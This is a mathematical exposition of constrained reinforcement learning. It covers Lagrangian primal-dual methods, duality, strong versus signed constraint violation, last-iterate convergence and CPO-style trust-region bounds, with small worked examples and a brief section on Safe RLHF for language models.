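Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. The opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$ when the policy is within the limit, which leaves $\mathcal{L} = J(\pi)$, but can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds it. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest $J(\pi)$ among those within the limit.

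Algorithms reverse the order and fix $\lambda$ first, because maximising $\mathcal{L}$ over policies is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $R - \lambda C$. The maximum, $D(\lambda)$, is called the dual function, and the algorithm then searches for the $\lambda$ that minimises it. The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the maximising policy, so gradient descent raises $\lambda$ when $J_C(\pi)$ is above $d$ and lowers it when $J_C(\pi)$ is below $d$.

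Solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each value of $\lambda$ is slow. Primal-dual methods instead take one small step on the policy (the primal variable), then one on the multiplier (the dual variable), and repeat. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse a version that stores a separate number for every state and action. With step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the updates in cost form are

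$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \lambda_k A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \quad \text{kept between } 0 \text{ and } \lambda_{\max}$$

The policy update makes an action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds $\lambda_k$ times its cost advantage. If the limit is 25, an iterate has a cost of 35 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.1. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the multiplier accumulates past violations and that the constraint influences the policy only through that total. The same holds for PPO-Lag, a common deep-learning version built on PPO. An agent that starts with $\lambda = 0$ pursues reward alone at first, and the penalty grows only when the agent breaks the limit.

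### Strong duality and the strictly feasible policy

Fixing $\lambda$ first could give a different answer from the original problem. The lowest value of $D$ is never below $J(\pi^*)$, the best reward within the limit, but in many constrained problems it is higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap in a CMDP is always zero if some policy stays strictly below the limit. This holds even though the reward may not be a concave function of the policy's parameters and the set of feasible parameters may not be convex, as in a small CMDP that Ding and colleagues construct.

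The proof considers the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. If a coin toss before each episode decides which of two policies to follow, the expected reward and expected cost are each halfway between those of the two policies. A CMDP always has a single randomised policy that achieves the same two values. The best reward at the average of two limits is therefore at least the average of the best rewards at those limits, so the function is concave. A concave curve never rises above its tangent at $d$, and the slope of that tangent is the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. With a penalty of $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost, no policy can gain by exceeding the limit.

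The requirement that some policy $\bar\pi$ costs at most $d - \xi$, for a margin $\xi > 0$, is known as Slater's condition. It also bounds the multiplier. Since the gap is zero, $J(\pi^*) = D(\lambda^*) \ge \mathcal{L}(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) \ge J(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, and so

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

If the strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$ earns 10 less than the best one and has a margin of 2, $\lambda^*$ is at most 5. With a margin of 0.1, the bound is 100, and the multiplier may have to grow much larger. The condition requires $\bar\pi$ to exist but does not require the agent to know it, so it is much weaker than requiring a safe starting policy.

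The algorithm can still depend on the size of the margin. Ding and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which requires a value for the margin $\xi$. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, obtain the margin by first solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that ignores reward and maximizes the constraint's slack.

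### What the standard theorem guarantees

For $K$ updates, with Slater's condition, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and exact values of every policy, Ding and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big) \le \frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{K}}, \qquad \Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]_+ \le \frac{2/\xi + 4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{K}}$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The mixture policy's expected reward and cost are the averages over the $K$ iterates. After a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the mixture is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The bound does not depend on the number of states, but the constants are large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\xi = 1$, total costs range from 0 to 100, and the theorem needs 3.6 billion updates to bring the average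 excess down to 1. When the agent has to estimate values from samples, the number of trajectories grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The multiplier update explains why the average is under control. Keeping $\lambda$ above zero can only raise it, so as long as $\lambda$ stays below its cap, each update satisfies $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \beta(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$. Adding these inequalities over the run gives

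$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\beta K}$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks as training continues. If $\lambda$ hits its cap, the inequality can fail, and a different proof is needed. Jain and colleagues give a general bound on the average violation with $\lambda_{\max} - \lambda^*$ in the denominator, so the cap has to be well above the optimal multiplier. Neither argument bounds any single term of the sum.

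Few people would want to deploy the mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it requires storing every iterate and that the policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly.

### A two-armed example

A problem with one state and two actions shows how the average can differ from the individual iterates. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy within the limit chooses each action half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5. Slater's condition holds with $\xi = 0.5$ because always choosing B has cost 0, so the formula above gives $\lambda^* \le 0.5/0.5 = 1$. The optimal multiplier is exactly 1.

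The agent always chooses the arm with the higher penalised reward, which is $1 - \lambda$ for A and 0 for B, and it chooses A when they tie. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.2, so it rises by 0.1 after each A and falls by 0.1 after each B.

| Update | $\lambda$ before the update | Arm chosen | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0, 0.1, …, 1.0 | A | +0.5 each |
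| 12 | 1.1 | B | −0.5 |
| 13 | 1.0 | A | +0.5 |
| 14 to 1,000 | 1.1 and 1.0 in turn | B and A in turn | −0.5 and +0.5 in turn |

Over 1,000 updates, the agent chooses A 505 times and B 495 times. The signed excess totals 5, or 0.005 per update, which matches the inequality because $\lambda$ ends at 1.0 and $1.0/(0.2 \times 1{,}000) = 0.005$. But the 505 iterates that choose A each break the limit by 0.5, so their positive excess totals 252.5. A run that stops after 1,000 updates ends with a policy that gets no reward, and one more update would give a policy at twice the limit.

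In the example, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to determine the policy, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a zero duality gap makes constrained reinforcement learning look no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding that multiplier. At $\lambda = 1$ both arms have a penalised reward of 0, so every policy maximises it, including the one that always chooses A.

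Whether the cancelling does any harm depends on what the limit is for. If a cost of 1 is a crash, the run has 505 crashes, and the best policy within the limit would have had about 500 over the same number of episodes. A bound on the signed average is therefore useful for limiting the expected number of failures over the whole run, but it does not limit how they cluster. With a step size of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the multiplier would need 1,000 updates to reach 1, and the agent would choose A throughout. The bound also does not help when each period has to meet the limit by itself, as with a daily cap on a factory's emissions.

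### Violations that cancel and violations that do not

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, separated the two ways of adding up violations for an agent that has to learn an unknown CMDP:

$$\text{signed: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k) - d\big]_+$$

Regret, the reward lost relative to the best feasible policy, also has signed and strong forms. Signed regret can be misleadingly low because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than $\pi^*$ and count as a negative loss. A small strong total implies a small signed one, but not the reverse. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that strong violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when signed violation is zero. In the two-armed example, the strong total grows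 by about 0.25 per update indefinitely.

Efroni and colleagues proved that algorithms based on linear programming keep the strong totals to order $\sqrt{K}$. They could bound only the signed totals for their Lagrangian algorithms, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible. The question mattered because Lagrangian methods still run on problems too large for linear programming to be practical.

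In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave the first proof that an efficient primal-dual algorithm can keep its strong totals sublinear, at order $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes. At that rate, halving the average excess per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at order $\sqrt{K}$.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reached $\sqrt{K}$ strong regret and violation with a multiplier that takes only two values. For episodes of $H$ steps, it is 0 if the current policy appears to meet the limit and $(H+1)/\xi$ if it does not. In the two-armed problem, these values are 0 and 4. A policy that chooses A with probability $p$ then has a penalised reward of $p$ up to the limit, and of $p - 4(p - 0.5) = 2 - 3p$ above it. The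 maximum is 0.5, at $p = 0.5$, so a policy cannot gain by exceeding the limit. Up to estimation error, no iterate can have a higher penalised reward than the best feasible policy, so regret measured this way has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones. The algorithm has to know the margin $\xi$ in advance.

A bound on the strong total also limits the number of episodes that exceed the limit by a given amount. If the total is $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed it by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the share of such episodes shrinks to zero if $V$ grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$. Müller and colleagues describe this as approximate safety in most episodes, and add that safety in every episode cannot be achieved without further assumptions. The constants again limit the practical value. For episodes of 10 steps with 100 states, 4 actions and one constraint, the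 leading term in the bound of Stradi and colleagues is about $200{,}000\sqrt{K}$, even without its logarithmic factors. An agent that incurs the highest possible cost at every step has a total of at most $10K$, so the bound is no better than this worst case until the agent has completed about 400 million episodes.

Müller and colleagues also tested whether cancelling happens in practice. They generated random CMDPs with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which high reward tended to go with breaking the constraint, and ran both the ordinary primal-dual algorithm and their own. The ordinary algorithm did better on signed regret, but its iterates kept swinging across the limit throughout the run. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but not smaller. The new algorithm's swings died out, but the researchers chose its step sizes by experiment, because those in the theorem would have needed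 far more episodes to show a benefit.

### Tightening the limit

An average that ends slightly above $d$ is easy to correct by having the algorithm aim for $d - \kappa$, with $\kappa$ a little larger than the expected error. Aiming for 0.49 in the two-armed example has the following effect over 1,000 updates.

| | Multiplier aims for 0.5 | Multiplier aims for 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.505 | 0.495 |
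| Signed excess over 0.5 | +5 | −5 |
| Iterates above 0.5 | 505 | 495 |
| Positive excess over 0.5 | 252.5 | 247.5 |

The average violation is now zero, but almost half of the iterates are still at twice the limit. In papers on Lagrangian methods, "zero constraint violation" often refers to this kind of average.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, used tightening to get a solution with zero violation and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where the best earlier method needed $1/\varepsilon^5$. Their algorithm collects data from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any given state and action, instead of running its policies in the environment. It averages its estimates of how often each action should occur in each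 state and derives one policy from the average. This avoids the mixture, but the guarantee covers only that final policy, and the samples can include any action, however dangerous.

Tightening the constraints helps more when combined with a strong bound. Müller and colleagues show that tightening them by an amount that shrinks slowly as $K$ grows gives full rather than approximate compliance in most episodes.

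### Making the last iterate settle

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the geometric cause of the swings with a simple game. One player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to lower it, and the solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times what it was at the start. In a CMDP, the bounds on $\lambda$ and on the action probabilities stop the outward spiral, and the iterates circle the solution instead.

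The usual remedy adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. In the two-armed example the best policy for a given $\lambda$ then chooses A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is exactly one half, so the right multiplier now gives the right policy. The response to $\lambda$ is smooth, though very steep when $\tau$ is small. In this example, the multiplier settles only if its step size is below $8\tau$. For $\tau = 0.01$ that limit is 0.08, so the multiplier would still oscillate with the original step of 0.2. A small bonus distorts the original problem less but requires smaller steps, which is one reason last-iterate theorems have slow rates.

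Many methods also shrink the multiplier slightly at every update, replacing $\lambda_k$ with $(1-\beta\mu)\lambda_k$ before adding the excess cost. This damps the swings, but the multiplier then settles where the shrinkage balances the increase, at $J_C(\pi) - d = \mu\lambda$. The final policy's cost is therefore slightly above the limit, unless the algorithm also tightens the limit.

With both devices, Müller and colleagues proved that the current iterate comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the limit after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates, when the values of each policy are known exactly. Lu and colleagues improved this considerably in October 2026. They start from dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely before each change of $\lambda$, and show that a single policy step per change is enough. Each change is so small that the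 best policy barely moves, so one step can keep the current policy close to it. The table counts policy-gradient evaluations and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Evaluations for error $\varepsilon$ | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, primal-dual | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $1/\varepsilon^{4}$ | 16 times |
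| The same, with a shrinking multiplier | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 32 times |
| The same, with a prepared first policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |

With a prepared first policy and $n$ policy steps for each change of $\lambda$, the exponent is $2 + 3/2^n$, or about 2.4 when $n = 3$.

Earlier dual-descent theorems also reached $1/\varepsilon^2$, but only under a coverage assumption, which requires that episodes have some chance of starting in every state. A robot, for example, would sometimes have to start at the top of a staircase or in the middle of a fall. Lu and colleagues removed this assumption, though they still require Slater's condition. They also allow several constraints, where some earlier results allow only one, and they avoid constants that can be arbitrarily large.

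Their opening figure compares the new method with the primal-dual algorithm of Ding and colleagues on the two arms from the example above, with the limit at 0.3. Over 1,000 updates, the older algorithm keeps oscillating, while the new one approaches the best reward and the limit. With $\mu = 0.01$ and a multiplier near 1, the new method should still settle about 0.01 above the limit.

In two larger tests, grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, the method converged faster than five earlier last-iterate methods and did not oscillate. Episodes started in a uniformly random state, so these tests give little evidence of how the method performs without the coverage assumption. Lu and colleagues also chose each method's settings by trying a grid of options and keeping the best one whose final policy exceeded the limit by at most 0.001. On real equipment, the runs with the rejected settings would have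 added to the harm done during training.

### The iterates before the last one

A last-iterate theorem describes where training ends up. The bound of Müller and colleagues takes effect only after a number of updates of order $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, and it does not limit how badly earlier policies violate the constraint. The fastest primal-dual result of Lu and colleagues requires a first policy that is nearly optimal for the starting multiplier. That multiplier is 0, so the algorithm begins by training an agent for reward alone, and this agent will usually violate the constraint where reward and safety conflict.

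The theorems also assume that the algorithm knows the value of each policy or can estimate it closely. It can do this without risk in a simulator, but in the real environment the agent has to run a policy to estimate its value, so any harm occurs before the estimate is available. Müller and colleagues extend last-iterate convergence to an agent that learns an unknown CMDP by acting in it, but their guarantee for the episodes during learning is the $K^{0.93}$ bound.

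### From tables to deep networks

Most of these results assume a table with one entry for each state and action. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to log-linear policies, where the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\varphi(s,a)\cdot\theta}$. Here $\varphi(s,a)$ is a fixed list of features that describes the state and action, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The rate of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ still holds if a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the action values of every iterate with an error of order $\varepsilon^4$, which is roughly one part in 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Earlier last-iterate results for log-linear policies required errors of order $\varepsilon^8$ or $\varepsilon^{16}$.

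The method fits the weights on a small set of representative state-action pairs, at most 5,050 for 100 features. It chooses pairs that span the features well, regardless of which states the current policy visits. It therefore requires a way to measure the value of actions in states the agent might never visit, or should never visit.

A deep network learns its features during training, so no fixed set of representative pairs exists and nobody can check the error condition in advance. Lu and colleagues leave this general case to future work. Ding and colleagues cover general smooth policies, which can include neural networks, but their guarantee applies only to the average over iterates and holds up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the relevant policies and values. The zero duality gap may also fail to hold, because its proof uses all randomised policies and a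 network can represent only some of them.

These methods are also hard to tune in practice, because the step sizes in the theorems depend on quantities that are usually unknown, such as the margin $\xi$. Jain and colleagues found that the results of Ding and colleagues' algorithm varied widely with its step sizes, even on a small grid world with known dynamics. They propose updates that have no step sizes to tune and were more robust in the same test, but their guarantee again applies to the average iterate.

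### The same scheme in language models

Developers also use Lagrangian methods to fine-tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to score well. Safe RLHF learns a separate cost model for harmful responses and maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected cost below a limit. Li and colleagues show that this method and several successors are versions of one Lagrangian scheme, and that they differ in how thoroughly they optimise the model before each change of the multiplier.

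Safe RLHF updates the model and the multiplier together, and has no guarantee for the last iterate, even though developers release that iterate and not a mixture. Li and colleagues propose "optimistic" updates, which use a forecast of the next gradient to counteract the rotation. They prove that the last iterate converges to the best solution if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For an actual neural network, they prove only that it ends up within some distance of that solution, which depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

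The limit applies to the cost model's average score over a distribution of prompts, so it permits harmful answers to a few prompts. Harm that the cost model does not detect does not count towards the limit.

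## Trust-region updates: a bound on the cost of each new policy

Lagrangian methods react to a violation only after it has happened. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, instead estimates the cost of a new policy before running it. CPO keeps each new policy within a trust region around the old one so that data from the old policy can still be used to estimate the new one's cost. Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction" at each update, and their theorem bounds the cost of each new policy separately, unlike the theorems for Lagrangian methods. At ordinary settings, however, the bound is higher than any cost the environment can produce.

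### Predicting cost from old data

The derivation starts from an exact identity. Let $\nu^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The change in cost is the cost advantage of the new policy's actions, judged against the old policy and averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The agent can estimate the advantages from old data, but it has no sample of those states because it has not yet run $\pi'$. CPO therefore uses the old states, which gives an approximate cost, or surrogate:

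$$L_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The surrogate can underestimate the cost of a new policy. Suppose a delivery robot takes a side road with probability 0.1 and, once there, speeds with probability 0.1. Each instance of speeding has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.01. An update raises both probabilities to 0.14. The surrogate adds 0.004 to the old cost for each change and predicts 0.018, but the true cost is 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. The difference of 0.0016 is the product of the two changes, which the surrogate leaves out because it counts visits to the side road at the old rate. If the limit is 0.018, the new policy passes the surrogate check but violates the constraint.

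Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps:

1. Let $\varepsilon_C = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|$, the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Replacing the new states with the old ones changes the result by at most $\frac{\varepsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\sum_s|\nu^{\pi'}(s)-\nu^\pi(s)|$.
2. The sum in that expression is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^\pi}[D_{TV}(s)]$. The total variation $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in $s$. One different action can lead to different states for the rest of the episode, which is why a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears.
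3. KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, controls total variation through Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage among those with $L_C(\pi) \le d$ and an average KL divergence from $\pi_k$ of at most $\delta$. Combining these conditions with the three steps gives the paper's Proposition 2:

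$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The new policy's cost may exceed the limit by at most the second term. This excess does not build up over a run, because each update starts from the actual cost of the current policy. In the robot example, the KL divergence is about 0.008 in both states, so a trust region of 0.01 would allow the update.

### How large is the slack?

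Suppose $\varepsilon_C = 1$, meaning that in some state the new policy's choice of action raises or lowers expected future cost by one unit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the slack is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so every policy satisfies the proposition's bound. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors.

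| $\gamma$ | Highest possible discounted cost | Slack for $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta$ that gives a slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

With these values of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon_C$, the slack is smaller than the highest possible cost only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.88, which corresponds to looking roughly eight steps ahead.

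One reply is that the proposition describes the worst case and that $\varepsilon_C$ is not a constant. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it shrinks as they approach each other. Suppose that the KL divergence is at most $\delta$ in every state, and that the most and least costly actions in any state differ by at most $G$ in expected future cost. Then $\varepsilon_C$ is at most $G\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the slack is at most

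$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,G}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $G = 1$, this slack is 99 instead of 1,400, and reducing it to 1 requires a $\delta$ of about 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁹. A slack of 99 is still almost as large as the highest possible cost.

CPO also limits only the average divergence. A state that takes up 0.1% of the agent's time can have a KL divergence of 10 and add only 0.01 to the average. The policy may therefore change almost completely in rarely visited states, which are likely to include the dangerous ones if the policy is already reasonably safe.

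The matching lower bound on reward also becomes loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that this bound, converted to reward per step, falls to minus infinity in the limit. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that trust-region algorithms nevertheless perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1, and derives a bound that stays meaningful in the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to constraints on long-run average cost and gives a worst-case bound on constraint violation.

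Achiam and colleagues do describe an update with no slack at all. It subtracts the worst-case error in advance, by requiring

$$L_C(\pi) + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)} \le d$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average divergence. With exact quantities and a safe starting policy, every iterate then meets the limit, and a similar penalty in the objective ensures that the reward never falls. They set this update aside because its steps would be too small. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C = 1$, a policy one unit below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only 5 × 10⁻⁹, unless the move also lowered the surrogate cost. If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, that allows a change from 0.5 to 0.50005. A trust region of 0.01 allows a change to 0.57. CPO takes the larger steps and gives up the guarantee that the limit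 holds.

### What the proposition assumes

Proposition 2 holds for any class of policies that contains the current one, including neural networks. It has no error probability $\omega$ because it assumes that the agent knows the true cost of the current policy, the true cost advantages and the true divergence. It also assumes that the agent solves the constrained subproblem exactly, though the bound on cost only requires the new policy to satisfy the two constraints, not to be optimal.

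The proposition also requires the subproblem to have a solution. It always has one while the current policy is within the limit, since keeping that policy is an option. If an earlier update has left the policy well above the limit, the trust region may contain no policy with a surrogate cost of $d$ or less, and the proposition then does not apply.

### The update that CPO runs

For a network with thousands of weights $\theta$, solving the subproblem exactly is too expensive. CPO replaces the reward and cost terms with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

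$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^\top\Delta\theta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. With one constraint, this problem has a closed-form solution. CPO computes a new multiplier for the cost at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from the previous update.

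All these inputs are estimates, which in the experiments came from learned value networks and 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience per update. With the ant and humanoid robots, the usual way of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated the cost gradient, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues corrected this by giving less weight to later costs in the estimate, a setting they found by trying several values.

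After computing a step, CPO uses a line search to shorten it until the sampled surrogate cost and divergence are within their limits. This catches errors from the straight-line approximation but not errors in the data, since the check uses the same data as the step. It also cannot measure the new policy's true cost, which the agent learns only by running the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the line search as a test against local approximations. *CSPO* says CPO's step "enforces feasibility at each iteration", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports.

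If the approximate problem has no solution, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest. Recovery may take several steps, and the agent's policy continues to exceed the cost limit in the meantime.

To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues add an extra cost in most of their experiments. They train a model to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and CPO constrains the original cost plus this prediction. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues makes the same kind of prediction, but they use it to reduce the reward instead of adding it to the cost.

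*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) attributes poor constraint satisfaction in practice to CPO's approximations. Its method first optimizes the action probabilities for each sampled state directly, rather than through the network's weights. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the exact optimum. The method then trains the network to match those probabilities. This avoids the straight-line approximation, but the action values are still estimates and the network may not match the probabilities exactly.

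### The paper's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay in a narrower safe area. In the Gather task, it collects apples and should avoid bombs. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which made the theoretical slack about 5,600 times $\varepsilon_C$.

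The measured costs were far closer to the limit than that. Averaged over 5 or 10 runs, CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in every environment and then kept it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training, but its cost went above or below the limit along the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates, until the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

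Fixed penalties were hard to set. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy with very high cost, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn reward.

These results are good evidence that CPO controls average cost better than the Lagrangian method it was tested against, but weaker evidence about each new policy. The curves average over runs, so some runs can be above the limit and others below it even when the curve sits on the limit. Most of the curves also include the extra prediction in the cost, which makes it higher than the true cost. In a separate comparison of true cost, CPO without the extra prediction was still close to the limit, and adding the prediction removed most of the remaining excess.

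Later work has tried to shrink the violations by changing the trust region. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) redefines the distance between policies so that, in the idealised version, every trust region contains only safe policies. The version for deep networks has to estimate the expected cost, and the paper reports that its violations are smaller than those of common alternatives but not zero.

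### Limiting the worst step of an episode

CPO limits the average total cost, so it allows a few steps of very high cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO; Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the highest single-step cost of an episode. The method adds the highest cost so far to the agent's state. Whenever a step's cost exceeds that maximum, the agent incurs the difference as a new cost. For example, step costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 give increments of 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 5. Because the maximum is now a sum, a version of CPO's bound applies.

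SCPO puts the slack inside the constraint, as in the cautious update that Achiam and colleagues set aside. The exact update therefore keeps every new policy's expected maximum cost within the limit. For episodes of $H+1$ steps, the slack is $(H+1)\sqrt{2\delta}$ times the largest expected advantage, or about 142 times for $H = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The slack appears to need another factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$, about 32 here, in the step from total variation to KL divergence, because the state weights in the proof add up to $H+1$ instead of 1.

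In one test, Zhao and colleagues compared the computed bound with the true value during training. The bound was only about 0.001 above true values of 0.01 to 0.05. At the start of training, however, it was sometimes below the true value, which they attribute to approximation errors. The computed quantity was therefore not a reliable upper bound at that stage.

Their other experiments set the cost limit to zero. The cost is never negative, so an upper bound on it can meet this limit only by being exactly zero. Until the agent has a policy with no cost, the exact subproblem has no solution, and the algorithm relies on recovery steps and a relaxed line search that the proposition does not cover. The reported near-zero cost after convergence is therefore an empirical finding.

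An expected maximum within the limit still allows bad episodes, as the SCPO paper acknowledges. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, or ASCPO, want the maximum to stay within the limit with high probability. They require its mean plus $k$ times its variance to be at most $d$. By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity lies far above its mean, the maximum then stays within $d$ with probability at least

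$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2 v_{\min} + 1}$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. If $v_{\min} = 0.01$, a probability of 0.99 requires $k$ to be about 100. The formula gives little assurance for consistent policies, since it falls towards zero as $v_{\min}$ does. Using the standard deviation in place of the variance would remove this dependence.

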